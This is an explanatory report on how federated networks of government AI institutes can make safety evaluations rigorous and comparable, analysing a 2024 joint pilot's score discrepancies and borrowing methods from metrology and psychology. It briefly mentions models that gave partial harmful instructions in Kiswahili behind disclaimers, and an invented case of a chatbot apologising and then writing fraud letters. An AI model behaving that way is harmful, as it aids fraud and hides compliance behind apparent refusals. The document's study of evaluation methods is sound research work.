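# Federated Research Networks and the Rigour and Comparability of AI Safety Evaluations

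## What evaluation networks are and what is asked of them

An AI safety evaluation is a set of tasks for an AI model and a rule for scoring the results. It measures a capability, such as finding flaws in software, or a safety property, such as refusing to help with a crime. AI developers evaluate their own models. Since November 2023, governments have also founded public institutes to run evaluations, and these institutes have begun to divide some of the work. A federated network is a group of institutes that keep their own staff, funds and mandates but agree to do some research using common methods. The main example is the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science ("the Network"), whose ten members are nine countries and the European Union.

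### The parts of an evaluation

To test whether a chatbot will help with bank fraud, an evaluator first needs an exact version of a model from a specific supplier. Two suppliers can serve the same model with materially different capabilities, according to the Network's *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), a guide for outside testers. The evaluator also needs tasks, or test items, such as perhaps 200 requests for a letter that tricks a customer into giving up a password. The evaluator then puts each request into a prompt, the full text that the model receives, and chooses settings such as temperature, which governs how much chance enters the model's choice of words, and reasoning effort, which governs how much the model works through a problem before it answers.

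A scoring rule then turns every answer into a mark. If the tasks are multiple-choice questions, a short program can compare each answer with a key. A letter to a bank customer has no key, so a human annotator or a second AI model, called a judge model, has to mark it. The judge model uses a rubric, a written scale of what an answer must contain to earn each mark. Judge models are cheap and quick, but they make mistakes, so a careful evaluator checks a sample of their verdicts against human ones.

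Last, the evaluator combines the marks into the reported score, and how it combines them changes what the score means. Suppose a model has a 30% chance of solving each of a hundred hacking tasks on each independent try. Its average success rate is 30%. If the evaluator allows five tries and counts a task as solved when any of them works, the expected score is 1 − 0.7⁵, or about 83%. The 30% describes a user who makes a single attempt, and the 83% describes an attacker who can make five and see which one worked.

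Some testing does not fit this template. Experts attack models by hand (red-teaming), and researchers run trials that compare people who have an AI model's help with people who have only a search engine. But most tests that institutes can share, repeat and check have the parts above, and any of those parts can differ between institutes.

### Rigour and comparability

Rigour is the degree to which an evaluation measures what it is meant to measure, with its uncertainty stated and its procedure documented. Measuring the right thing is the hard part, because nobody can observe a property like "willingness to assist fraud" directly. The score is a stand-in for the property, and evaluators call the quality of this stand-in construct validity. Comparability is the degree to which a difference between two scores comes from the models rather than from the people, software or settings used to test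 them. It depends on repeatability, which is agreement between repeated runs by one institute under the same conditions, and on reproducibility, which is agreement between institutes that give the same test to the same model.

Evaluation results can be comparable without being rigorous. In an invented example, three institutes in three countries test one chatbot with the same 200 fraud requests, the same prompt and the same settings. They also use the same scoring program, which counts an answer as a refusal whenever it contains the words "I can't help". Each institute reports a refusal rate of 92%, with a margin of about four percentage points. A fraud investigator then reads the 184 answers counted as refusals and finds that in 60 of them the model apologised and then did what was asked. The real refusal rate is 62%. All three institutes measured how often the model apologised, and a fourth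 using the same program would only have made the wrong figure seem more reliable. The margin doesn't reflect the mistake because it covers sampling error, not errors in the scoring rule.

Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues (2026) report in *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* that in one of the Network's joint exercises, some models gave partial harmful instructions in Kiswahili despite attaching disclaimers.

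In the reverse case, each institute has fraud investigators read every answer, and each tests a different company's model. One asks every question once, in English, another asks in Kiswahili, and the third lets its testers argue with the model for up to ten turns. The refusal rates are 62%, 48% and 35%. Each may be a sound measure of what its institute tested, but nobody can use them to rank the three models, because the language and the testers' persistence changed along with the model.

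Rigour and comparability can also conflict. If every institute must use an identical prompt, a model that handles this prompt badly will get a low score that reveals little about what it can do. If each institute instead adjusts prompts, tools and settings until the model shows its ability (the field calls this elicitation), the score better reflects what that model can do, but staff skill also affects the comparison. The Network's guidance is sensible and resolves part of this conflict, though it leaves a good deal to judgement. Under this guidance, scoring should always be the same across the models being compared, while the strictness of the rules for producing the answers depends on what the evaluator wants to learn.

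Institutions have started to demand both qualities before there are settled methods for achieving them. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI requires evaluations to demonstrate validity and reproducibility. But in early 2026 the US standards agency NIST wrote that consistent practices to support validity, transparency and reproducibility "are only beginning to emerge".

### Why governments want more than one institute

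Britain and the United States announced the first two institutes in November 2023, around the time of an AI safety summit in Britain, to gain the technical capacity to test cutting-edge models themselves, TIME reported. Without it, a government must rely on what developers tell it. This explains why a government wants its own institute, but not why it should want other countries to have them too.

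Language is one reason. The Network's members agreed that safeguards may work differently depending on where and how people use a system, according to the UK AI Security Institute's summary, *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations*. A team in London can translate a test into Kiswahili or Korean, but it needs native speakers to tell whether the translation is natural and whether the system's answer is dangerous. Cost is another reason, because testing takes specialist staff and computing power, and few countries can pay for every kind of test.

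Having several institutes also gives some protection against the loss of any one of them. The British institute has no legal power to make companies share their models, so it depends on their goodwill. *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) reports that in September 2026 the White House asked the leading US companies to withhold new models from the British institute until US agencies had finished their own reviews. The institute regained access after 17 days. Other institutes could have filled in during that time only if they had their own access, so a network whose members all need permission from the same few companies gives less protection than its size suggests.

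A network can also provide second opinions. *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter from AI Evaluator Forum with more than a hundred signatories, asks AI companies to admit several evaluation organisations and encourage them to share how their conclusions differ. The letter concerns outside testers who work inside companies, but the same reasoning applies to governments, because evaluators seldom notice their own blind spots. Differing conclusions are useful only if the evaluations are comparable enough to trace the cause. If two institutes disagree about a model and nobody can rule out a difference in software or settings, their disagreement reveals little about the model.

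### Three ways to organise the work

One option is a central laboratory that tests models for everyone. The same people apply the same method with the same software, so the results are comparable with little extra effort, and nobody pays for equipment twice. No such laboratory exists for the whole world. The British institute comes nearest in one respect, because it has tested models before their release with a degree of access that, according to *Signals in the Noise* (2026), no other independent body has achieved. The design's weakness is that nobody repeats the work. In the invented fraud case, a central laboratory would have published 92% and no outsider could have corrected it. Such a laboratory would also have to hire speakers of every language that mattered, or leave some languages out.

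In a network of equals, the members agree on methods, and each can design, run and score tests itself. This should make them more independent, since an institute that can run the whole test can also contradict its partners. It also brings in people who already speak the local languages. The members can spread the cost by dividing topics among themselves, although each still needs its own computing power and access to models. Their results will be comparable only if they write a common method, follow it and check that they have done so.

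Hub-and-spoke lies between these two. A central body, the hub, coordinates, funds or equips several partner institutions, the spokes, which carry out parts of the work. Ideally the hub supplies a single method and the costly equipment, and the spokes supply languages, local knowledge and additional staff. This is the cheapest way for a small institute to take part, but it makes the institute dependent on the hub. Adan and colleagues distinguish design authority, which is control over what the partners test and how they score it, from infrastructure authority, which is control over the computing power, data, funding and model access that the test needs. A spoke may have some design authority but no infrastructure authority, in which case it can write excellent tasks and still be unable to find out whether the hub ran them properly.

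Actual arrangements mix these designs. The Network is set up as a group of equals, but Adan and colleagues found that in its joint exercises, the institutes that led the work also ran the models and built the analysis tools, which is much closer to hub-and-spoke.

### The Network and its powers

At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, governments announced that they intended to cooperate, and that November they launched the Network in San Francisco under the name International Network of AI Safety Institutes. Its members were Australia, Britain, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea and the United States. The United States was the first chair, according to ANSI's *U.S. Launches International AI Safety Network with Global Partners* (2024). In their *Mission statement* (2024), the members described the Network as a "forum" for technical expertise and chose four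 areas of work: research, testing, guidance and the inclusion of countries at all levels of development.

That statement is cautiously worded. All four areas carry the qualifier "as appropriate" or "where appropriate", and the members say they "plan" and "intend" to act but do not commit to it. It gives the Network no power to demand a model from a company, stop a release or oblige a member to adopt a method. *Signals in the Noise* points out that the earliest institutes, those of Britain, the United States and Japan, also have no binding regulatory authority and cannot impose sanctions. Any powers a member has come from its own law.

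In December 2025 the members met in San Diego and adopted the present name, which drops the word "safety". The UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*, a press release of 9 December, presented the change as a new focus on the science of measurement and announced that Britain would become Network Coordinator. This narrower focus has also narrowed the network's output. At their next meeting, in Seoul in July 2026, the members completed their first guidance document, which deals with automated evaluations that use existing tests. UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) says that agreement on method "should enhance comparability between evaluations", and names AI agents, systems that carry out tasks with software tools, as the next subject.

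Membership has not changed since the launch. UK AISI listed the same ten members in July 2026, and Adan and colleagues still counted ten that November. Britain still appears to be the coordinator, but UK AISI described that role in February as one "in 2026", so it is unclear who will coordinate after that.

The position of the United States is less clear. It took part in the Network's first two published joint exercises, missed the third, in July 2025, and then hosted the San Diego meeting. It remains a member, with openly national aims. In NIST's *International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science Publishes Consensus Areas* (2026), the agency wrote that its AI centre takes part to further practices that "promote innovation, reflect American values, and counter authoritarian influence". *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026), a critique of current AI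 governance, describes the Network as frayed and its coordinating function as "increasingly nominal" because the United States withdrew from joint testing, but this record is limited evidence of a withdrawal. Whether the United States would join another exercise is unknown, because Adan and colleagues found no published exercise after the one it missed.

Most countries are outside the Network, and most have no frontier laboratory (a company that trains the most capable AI models). Some of them are uneasy about leaving the tests to others. India is not a member, and an October 2026 opinion piece in the Hindustan Times, *India must urgently get its own AI Safety Institute*, warned that if the country waits, others will define AI safety for the developing world.

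Evaluation networks raise two questions. The first is whether institutes with different funding, languages, staff and access to models can produce evaluations that are sound and comparable across institutes. The second is whether a hub-and-spoke network suits a country that has no frontier laboratory but wants its own evaluation research and alignment research, which studies how to make AI systems act as people intend. Even if the answer to the first is yes, the second remains open, because a hub can produce sound and comparable scores for years while its spokes never learn to run a test without it.

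## Why the same test gives different scores in different institutes

In October and November 2024, shortly before the Network's founding meeting in San Francisco, the American, British and Singaporean institutes tried out joint testing on Llama 3.1 405B, an open-weight model that anyone with enough computing power can download and run. They gave it three public tests that have little to do with safety. They knew that at least two of these were probably too easy to tell good models apart, but their purpose was to see how separate teams would carry out the same test and what they would have to settle before trying anything harder.

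The International Network of AI Safety Institutes published its account of the exercise, *Improving International Testing of Foundation Models*, on 20 November 2024. The account gives one of Singapore's scores before and after correction, which shows how large an error a competent team can make without noticing.

### The 2024 pilot

GSM8K is a set of school arithmetic word problems. All three institutes showed the model eight solved problems and asked it to reason step by step before answering, and the American and Singaporean teams used the same eight. But Singapore measured a score of 89.9%, Britain 94.8% and the United States 96.4%. The teams then exchanged code and output logs, read the model's answers together and found two causes. They had used different parsers, the programs that pick the final answer out of the model's text, and different token limits, which cap the length of an answer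 (a token is a word or part of one).

Singapore's corrected score was 96.2%. The institutes did not publish how much each cause contributed, but either could lower a score in this way. If the parser misses a correct answer, or the model runs out of tokens halfway through its reasoning, the scoring program records a zero, which a table of totals does not distinguish from a zero for an arithmetic mistake.

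SQuAD2.0 is a reading test in which some questions have no answer in the passage, and a model loses marks for making one up. Its score, F1, combines precision (how much of the model's answer is correct) with recall (how much of the correct answer the model gave). For this test, the teams deliberately wrote different prompts to see how much the prompt affected the score.

| Institute | GSM8K, % correct | SQuAD2.0, F1 in % | Prompt for SQuAD2.0 |
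|---|---|---|---|
| Singapore | 89.9, corrected to 96.2 | 77.5 | Four examples, basic instructions, no step-by-step reasoning |
| UK | 94.8 ± 0.6 | 73.3 ± 0.4 | No examples, basic instructions, no step-by-step reasoning |
| US | 96.4 ± 0.5 | 82.7 ± 0.3 | No examples, detailed instructions, step-by-step reasoning |

The American team changed several things at once and also spent extra time improving its prompt, so readers cannot tell from its score which change helped. The British and Singaporean prompts were more alike. The main stated difference was that Singapore's included four examples, and the two scores were 4.2 points apart.

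Only the American institute ran the third test, MMMLU, which covers fourteen languages, so there are no scores from other institutes to compare. The model did best in English and much worse in Yoruba and Swahili. Part of this gap may exist because the American team wrote its examples of step-by-step reasoning in English for every language. The teams also used two software platforms, Moonshot and Inspect, but did not publish separate scores for each, so readers cannot tell from the pilot whether the platform affected the results.

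### Splitting the spread into its parts

A simple model helps to sort these differences:

score = true value + institute effect + run error

The true value here is the average that a very large number of institutes would get if they all ran the test. The institute effect is the amount by which one institute's way of testing raises or lowers all its scores. The run error is whatever changes when the same institute repeats the test in the same way. If the institute effect and the run error are independent, their variances add up:

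reproducibility variance = between-institute variance + repeatability variance

Variance is the square of the standard deviation, which measures the typical distance from the average. Reproducibility variance describes how much single scores from different institutes differ. It is the sum of between-institute variance, which is due to institute effects, and repeatability variance, which is due to run error.

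The model cannot detect a mistake that every institute shares, because the mistake becomes part of the "true value". In the invented fraud test, for example, the shared scoring program would leave the between-institute variance close to zero.

The three SQuAD2.0 scores average 77.8 and lie 0.3 below, 4.5 below and 4.9 above that average. The squares of these distances add up to about 44.3, and dividing by two (one less than the number of institutes) gives a variance of 22.2, or a standard deviation of 4.7 points. The institutes stated uncertainties of 0.3 and 0.4, which correspond to a variance of about 0.12. If that figure represents the run error, more than 99% of the variance comes from differences between institutes. Someone who saw only the British result, 73.3 ± 0.4, would have had no reason to expect another government institute to get 82.7 from the same model.

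Four times as many questions would have halved the stated uncertainty but reduced the overall standard deviation only from 4.71 to 4.70 points. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (Messing, 2026) shows the same problem with simulated tests. When an error margin ignores the choice of prompt and judge model, adding questions makes it less trustworthy, because the margin shrinks while the score stays off by the same amount.

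The standard deviation between the three institutes' GSM8K scores fell from 3.4 points to 0.9 after Singapore's correction. Shared debugging therefore removed over nine tenths of the variance.

These estimates of spread are very rough because three scores provide only two independent pieces of information about how far institutes differ. If institute effects follow a bell curve, the 95% confidence interval for the SQuAD2.0 standard deviation of 4.7 points runs from about 2.5 to 30 points. If ten institutes, the size of the whole Network, had shown the same spread, the interval would be about 3.2 to 8.6 points. The three teams also chose contrasting prompts, so the 4.7 points are a better measure of how much scores vary between those prompts than of how much institutes differ in ordinary work.

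### What the ± values cover

The pilot's account does not define its ± values, but readers can check them using GSM8K, which has 1,319 questions. When each answer is either right or wrong, the standard error of a score is √(p(1 − p)/n), where p is the share of correct answers and n is the number of questions. For the British score this gives √(0.948 × 0.052/1,319), or 0.61 percentage points, and for the American score 0.51. Both match the published values after rounding. The ± is therefore one standard error, and a 95% margin would be about twice as wide.

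This formula estimates how much the score would change with a fresh set of similar questions, not how much it would change if the institute ran the same questions again. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026) calls performance on the fixed set "benchmark accuracy" and performance on all similar questions "generalized accuracy". NIST notes in its summary of the paper that the simple formula gives too wide a margin for the fixed set. So the SQuAD2.0 calculation above probably overstates the run error, and the institutes' share of the variance is, if anything, larger.

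The distinction also affects whether Britain and the United States still disagreed on GSM8K after the debugging. Their scores were 1.6 points apart. If the two runs were independent, the standard error of the difference would be √(0.6² + 0.5²), or about 0.8 points, so the gap would be about two standard errors. Chance alone would produce a gap that large about one time in twenty.

But the runs weren't independent, because both teams gave the same model the same questions, and a question that was hard in one run was likely to be hard in the other. A paired comparison accounts for this by looking only at the questions on which the runs disagreed and counting how often each did better. The British run missed about 69 questions and the American run about 48. If all 48 were among the 69, the runs disagreed on 21 questions, all in the American run's favour, and the gap would be 4.6 standard errors.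 If the runs had no missed question in common, they disagreed on 117 questions, split 69 to 48, and the gap would be only 1.9 standard errors. The real figure must lie between the two, and since the model was the same, it is probably well above 1.9. Some difference in method therefore very likely remained after the debugging. The institutes had exchanged the logs that would settle this, but they published only totals.

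*Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) calculates how much pairing helps when comparing two models on a programming test with 164 questions. When the scores were treated as independent, they had to differ by about 11 points for the difference to be statistically significant. Pairing reduced this to 8 points, and pairing combined with averaging over repeated answers reduced it to between 2 and 4. Institutes can use pairing without rerunning the test, provided they keep the result for each question.

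### Where the differences come from

The pilot's account lists many choices that can change a score, from the exact model version to the scoring method, but the pilot measured the effects of only a few. Researchers have since measured most of the others, usually on open-weight models much smaller than the leading ones, because they can run those models themselves and change one thing at a time.

The first choice is which version or copy of the model to test. Developers sometimes update a model without changing its name, so Epoch AI, a research group that runs its own benchmarks, does not merge results from versions released on different days. Open weights don't change in this way, but copies of them can differ because whoever runs the model can save memory by rounding its parameters from 16 bits to 8 or 4, which is called quantisation. *Optimizing AI Inference Across the Deployment Stack*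 (2026) summarises more than 500,000 evaluations of the Llama 3.1 family, including the pilot's 405B model. The best 8-bit format caused no detectable loss of accuracy, and another reduced it by 1 to 3%. Rounding to fewer bits lowers scores more. *Quantitative Analysis of Performance Drop in DeepSeek Model Quantization* (2025) reports that the average score for one version of DeepSeek-V3 fell by 1.35% in a common 4-bit format and by 14.66% in a 2-bit one. *Quantization Inflates Reasoning* (2026) reports that 4-bit models lose more accuracy on reasoning tests than on general ones.

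Total scores can hide much of this effect. In *The Noise Floor of a Quantization Comparison*, Blagojevich and Sunderland (2026) tested models that pick one option from a fixed list. On 31,275 questions, the number of correct answers from the larger model and its 4-bit copy differed by only six. Yet the copy got 436 questions wrong that the original had got right, and nearly as many right that the original had got wrong. Two institutes with different copies could report the same score and still disagree about hundreds of individual cases, which matters if they want to study particular failures.

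Scores also depend on which supplier hosts the model. Epoch AI's *Why benchmarking is hard* compared several suppliers of each of several open models in late 2025, using the same science test, GPQA Diamond. Scores differed between suppliers for every model. Some suppliers returned empty or cut-off answers, others enforced a lower token limit than they advertised, and one never received the setting for reasoning effort, so the model performed the same at "low" as at "high". Suppliers did worse with the newest models, which are the ones a government institute most wants to test.

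An institute that runs the model on its own machines avoids these faults but has to choose an inference engine, the software that loads the parameters and generates the answers. In *The Silent Hyperparameter*, Pape, Evertz and Schönherr (2026) changed only the engine, keeping the parameters, prompts, settings and hardware the same. One small reasoning model's score on GSM8K, the arithmetic test used in the pilot, varied by 16.6 points. This was an extreme case. Excluding one engine, Ollama, reduces the gap to 4.9 points, and three other models' scores varied by less than half a point even with Ollama included. But the small model's score also varied by 8.9 points on a safety test that measures how often attackers can get past a model's refusals. An institute could easily mistake a change of that size for a change in the model's safety.

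Scores also depend on sampling settings and on the software that runs the model. *What We Observe as LLM Behavior Can Be a Side-effect of Inference Backend* (Masoudian, Elchafei and colleagues, 2026) left every engine or software wrapper on its default settings and attributed roughly 39% of the variation in scores to the software itself. The rest came from random sampling and from differences between the default settings, which testers can match. The models had only about a billion parameters, so the share may be different for large models.

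Chance also matters more on short tests. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) cites shifts of 5 to 15 points on mathematics tests from changing only the random seed, the number that starts the sampling. Setting the temperature to zero removes the sampling by making the model always pick its most probable next token, but other sources of run error can remain. When Blagojevich and Sunderland restarted one engine with identical settings, up to 22 of 2,400 answers changed, while another engine reproduced every answer.

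The evidence on prompts is mixed, but changing the approach matters more than changing the wording. When Epoch AI tried several prompts and temperatures with one reasoning model on GPQA Diamond, the scores ranged from 74% to 80%, a range that chance could explain on a test of only 198 questions. In Messing's analysis of a safety test, rewording the prompt accounted for less than 0.5% of the variance. *Benchmark Scores Are Pipeline-Dependent* (Berriche, Shalby and colleagues, 2026) compared prompts with no examples, with a few examples and with step-by-step reasoning on a cybersecurity task, and found that scores differed by up to 40 points, with a median difference of 7 points. Similarly, the large gap on SQuAD2.0 in the pilot came with different amounts of reasoning and instruction, not with a change of wording.

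Berriche and colleagues examined eight cybersecurity tests in all and found that the two causes identified in the pilot, token limits and parsers, could have much larger effects. One test allowed the model five tokens for its answer, but the service that hosted GPT-5.4 rejected any limit below 16. Every request failed, and GPT-5.4 scored 0.3% only because the scoring program found a few "correct" letters in the error messages. With a limit of 16, it scored 81.4%. In another test, the parser could read only two of Gemma-4's 1,000 answers. Both were correct, and the test's own rule excluded unreadable answers, so the model scored 100%. Counting all 1,000 answers gave 0.2%, and a better set-up gave 70.9%. These are the worst cases, and where the researchers compared different parsers, the median effect was only 1.3 points. A bad parser therefore barely changes most models' scores but wipes out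 nearly all of a few models' scores, so a test that works well on one model may not work on another.

The final step is scoring, and most safety tests, unlike GSM8K, have no answer key. In Messing's analysis, differences among three judge models accounted for 43.8% of the variance in the average safety score, and a further 16.7% came from judges disagreeing about particular replies. The sample was small, with 141 replies to 36 prompts, but *Safety Benchmarks as Measurement Instruments* (2026) also suggests that scoring has a large effect. Changing the scoring method alone typically moved the share of "unsafe" replies by 15.5 points, compared with 9.9 points for changing the set of prompts alone. If scoring matters this much, the pilot's arithmetic test was an easy case, and institutes that compare safety scores should expect larger differences.

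Institutes testing AI agents must also choose a scaffold, the program that gives the agent its tools and instructions, and decide how much memory and processing power to allow. In Epoch AI's review, the choice of scaffold changed GPT-5's results on a programming test by up to 11%. In Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals*, from early 2026, the same Claude model scored 6 percentage points higher on a set of computer tasks with unlimited memory and processing power than with the strictest limits.

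### Errors and choices

On GSM8K, the scores converged once the institutes found and corrected a fault. On SQuAD2.0, all three prompts were reasonable ways to give the test, so debugging could not have removed the difference between 73.3 and 82.7. To resolve a difference like this, the institutes have to decide what they want to measure, such as how the model responds to an ordinary user or how well it can do with expert help.

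A single setting, such as the memory limit, can both cause a test to malfunction and change how hard it is. Anthropic found that tight memory limits stopped some tasks for reasons unrelated to the model's ability. Raising the limits to three times the recommended level cut these failures from 5.8% to 2.1% of tasks, while the model's score changed no more than chance would explain. Above that level, the score rose faster than the failures fell, because the agent could now use methods that needed more memory. Extra memory therefore fixed the test up to three times the recommended level, but beyond that it created a different, easier test. An institute has to try several levels to find that boundary.

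Berriche and colleagues treat some scoring choices as questions of judgement that a common program can make explicit but cannot resolve. For example, hacking groups often go by several names, and a tester has to decide whether an answer that gives a different name for the right group earns full credit, part credit or none. When they applied one set of rules to all eight tests, nine of the ten models moved by at least three places in the ranking on at least one test. The exception was GPT-5.4, which never moved by more than one place. Standard settings make scores more comparable, but they also make every result depend on one team's judgement.

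To separate errors from choices, readers need to know what each tester did, and testers often don't report it. *Every Eval Ever* (Batzner, Nelaturu and colleagues, 2026) collected results for more than 22,000 models, and 98% of the entries did not identify the service on which the model ran. In 2024, Epoch AI measured a score of 55%, with a margin of 3 points, for a Claude model whose developer had reported 65% on the same science test. Epoch AI suspected that the settings differed but could not confirm it, because developers often don't publish their prompts and temperatures.

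Large disagreements are not inevitable, though. In a later comparison on that test, Epoch AI found no significant difference between its scores and those that developers reported for the top models. This is encouraging, but it covers only a simple multiple-choice test, with so few questions that the comparison could have missed a gap of several points.

An automatic check can at least show which scores to investigate. *Evaluation Cards* (2026) proposes flagging any two scores for the same model and test that differ by more than 5% of the scale. This rule would have flagged Singapore's first GSM8K score, but also the gap between the American and British scores on SQuAD2.0, where nothing was wrong. It would have missed the 1.6-point gap that remained between Britain and the United States on GSM8K. To investigate that gap, the institutes would need to compare the answers question by question.

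The pilot teams discussed agreeing on settings before a test to deal with differences that come from legitimate choices, and they also tried reporting the range of scores under several prompts. On SQuAD2.0 that range would be 73 to 83, and a government would learn more about the model from it than from any one of the three scores with its ± 0.4.

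## How other sciences keep many laboratories consistent

The institutes in the 2024 pilot discovered Singapore's faulty score because two other institutes had run the same arithmetic test. Chemists and physicists routinely compare results between laboratories in this way and have written international standards for doing so. Psychologists and economists started later and get messier results, but their problems are closer to those of AI evaluation because they too study properties that can't be measured directly.

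### Proficiency testing

A town that has its drinking water tested for lead needs to know whether it can trust the laboratory. In a proficiency test, an organiser sends the same material to many laboratories and compares each result with a reference value. A standard from ISO (2015), the international standards body, updated in 2022, sets out the statistics for these tests. The purposes it lists for them include finding problems in laboratories, checking laboratories' claims about their own uncertainty and educating participants.

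The organiser first prepares one batch of water and divides it into bottles. It then measures several bottles to confirm that they are alike, since differences between bottles could make two good laboratories disagree. The *CPT Statistical Manual* (2019) from Chemical Proficiency Testing, an Australian government scheme, includes a procedure for this check.

Next, the organiser sets the reference value, which chemists call the assigned value. ISO describes five ways to do this: making the sample to a known recipe, using a certified reference material, relying on one laboratory's measurement, combining the results of several expert laboratories, and combining the participants' own results. ISO sees advantages in a value that doesn't depend on the participants, and the 2024 pilot illustrates one of them. The institutes' GSM8K scores averaged 93.7% at first and 95.8% after Singapore's correction.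 If the institutes had used their own average as the reference, Singapore's error would have lowered it by about two points and made the American score look too high.

Each laboratory then measures its bottle and reports a result with its uncertainty. The organiser turns the result into a score, most simply a z-score:

z = (laboratory's result − assigned value) / σ

Here σ is a standard deviation that the organiser sets for the scheme, ideally based on how accurate the results need to be for their intended use. Eurachem's *Understanding PT performance assessment*, a 2024 leaflet for laboratories, gives the usual limits for the absolute value of the z-score. A value up to 2 is acceptable, between 2 and 3 is a warning, and 3 or more is a signal to act. The laboratory then finds and corrects the cause, and the next round shows whether the correction worked.

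The z-score ignores the uncertainty that the laboratory reported. The E_n number takes it into account:

E_n = (laboratory's result − assigned value) / √(U_lab² + U_ref²)

U_lab and U_ref are the expanded uncertainties of the laboratory's result and of the assigned value. Each is about two standard errors, which gives roughly 95% confidence. A laboratory passes if its E_n is between −1 and 1.

In an invented example, the assigned value for lead is 10.0 ± 0.2 micrograms per litre and σ is 0.5.

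| Laboratory | Result, micrograms per litre | z | E_n |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10.8 ± 1.0 | 1.6 | 0.78 |
| B | 10.8 ± 0.3 | 1.6 | 2.22 |
| C | 11.7 ± 2.0 | 3.4 | 0.85 |

Laboratory A passes on both E_n and the z-score. Laboratory B got the same result as A but fails on E_n because it claimed more precision than it had. Laboratory C accurately reported its large uncertainty, so it passes on E_n, but its z-score shows that its result is too far off to be useful.

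An organiser can also use the E_n formula to compare two laboratories directly. On the pilot's reading test, SQuAD2.0, Britain reported a score of 73.3 ± 0.4 and the United States 82.7 ± 0.3, a difference of 9.4. Doubling each standard error gives expanded uncertainties of 0.8 and 0.6, so E_n is 9.4 / √(0.8² + 0.6²) = 9.4. Any value above 1 is a failure. The stated uncertainties did not cover the choice of prompt, so a chemist would tell the two laboratories either to agree on a prompt or to state a much larger uncertainty.

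ISO's standard also covers results that are categories instead of numbers, which would suit verdicts such as "refused" and "complied". According to the standard, an advanced degree in statistics is not enough to design a proficiency testing scheme, because ordinary training often leaves out comparisons between laboratories. An AI network running such a scheme would benefit from hiring someone who has run one in another field.

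### Key comparisons between national institutes

National metrology institutes maintain their countries' measurement standards, such as those for mass and temperature. Since 1999 they have checked each other's standards under the Mutual Recognition Arrangement of the International Committee for Weights and Measures (CIPM). According to *CIPM Mutual Recognition Arrangement*, a page from Japan's national institute, AIST, institutes from 38 countries and two international organisations signed at the start. By January 2021 the arrangement covered institutes from 63 member states and 39 associates, along with four international organisations. It aims to establish how closely national standards agree and to let countries accept each other's calibration certificates.

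The evidence comes from key comparisons, in which several institutes measure the same thing and the organisers calculate a reference value from the results. They then publish each institute's degree of equivalence, the difference between its result and the reference value, with the uncertainty of that difference. Users can see how far apart two countries' measurements are, which a pass-or-fail result would not show.

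An institute can be compared with the world reference without joining the worldwide comparison. Regional groups hold their own comparisons, and a few linking institutes take part in both. Suppose a linking institute's thermometer reads 0.2 thousandths of a degree above the world reference, and in the regional comparison a smaller institute's reads 0.3 thousandths above the linking institute's. The smaller institute's thermometer is then about 0.5 thousandths above the world reference, with a larger uncertainty because the estimate combines two comparisons. AI institutes outside the Network could use the same method to connect their results to its joint exercises if one institute had run the same test in both groups.

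Each national institute also lists the measurements it can make and how accurately. Experts from its region review the list, and a joint committee approves it before it appears in a public database. Recognition therefore applies to particular measurements, so a small institute can earn it for the few things it does well. CIPM's *Recommendations from the Working Group* (2016) reports almost 1,400 comparisons and more than 24,000 of these capability entries. The system takes a lot of upkeep. According to OECD's *BIPM review of the implementation and operation of the CIPM MRA*, the changes that followed a review of the arrangement were mostly in place by the end of 2018, but renewing the database took until October 2019.

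### One protocol in many psychology laboratories

Psychologists can test consistency by asking many laboratories to repeat one experiment under one protocol and measuring how much the results vary, since they have no physical sample to send from one laboratory to another. In the first Many Labs project, 36 research groups repeated the same 13 experiments. *Psychology, replication & beyond*, a review of such projects, reports that for most of the experiments the real variation between groups was absent, small or moderate. The results differed more between experiments than between research groups.

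The next, larger project, *Many Labs 2* (2018), repeated 28 experiments with 15,305 participants in 125 samples from 36 countries and territories. Other experts reviewed the protocols in advance, and each experiment used about half of the samples. In 15 of the 28 cases, the new results supported the original finding at the usual level of significance. The median effect was 0.15 standard deviations, compared with 0.60 in the original studies.

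Statisticians use a standard deviation called τ (tau) to describe how much an effect differs between sites, after allowing for chance. If an effect averages 0.60 and τ is 0.10, about 95% of sites have a true effect between 0.40 and 0.80. *Many Labs 2* found that τ exceeded 0.20 for only one effect and was near or slightly above 0.10 for eight others. Statistical tests detected real variation between sites for 11 of the 28 effects, mostly the larger ones.

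This agreement is partly a result of weak effects. When an experiment finds almost no effect at any site, the results have little room to differ. Only one of the near-zero effects varied detectably between sites. AI evaluators have the same problem with tests that are too easy or too hard. If several institutes all measure scores near 100%, they have learned little about whether they would agree on a harder test.

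Other multi-site studies have had similar results. *Kinds of Replication* cites an analysis of 68 effects from experiments that several laboratories repeated under shared plans, which found little or no variation between laboratories in most cases. But *Misguided Effort with Elusive Implications*, a commentary on a multi-laboratory test of whether self-control runs down with use, notes moderate variation between laboratories despite a strict protocol. It suggests that laboratories may have carried out the protocol differently, although the variation was not statistically significant and may not matter.

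A single small site can produce misleading results. In *How strong is the rhythm of perception?*, a 2025 replication of a hearing experiment, the teams with the strongest and weakest results could have reached opposite conclusions if they had worked alone. This comparison involved only 13 people and deliberately used the two extremes, so it overstates how much teams normally differ.

The evidence that culture makes little difference is also weaker than it looks. *Many Labs 2* found little difference between Western, educated, industrialised, rich and democratic populations and others. *Methodological concerns underlying a lack of evidence for cultural heterogeneity* (2024) reanalysed the data and mostly agreed, but also found that the project had little chance of detecting such differences. Its results therefore don't show that a test designed in one country will work equally well in all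 the others.

Differences in language make it harder to keep a protocol constant. The Psychological Science Accelerator, a network of laboratories that run studies together, publishes a step-by-step *Translation Process* for its members. For one study of how people picture objects they read about, the *Translation protocol* let teams outside the United States choose the wording when translating the original materials into their local languages, but required them to follow the Accelerator's method.

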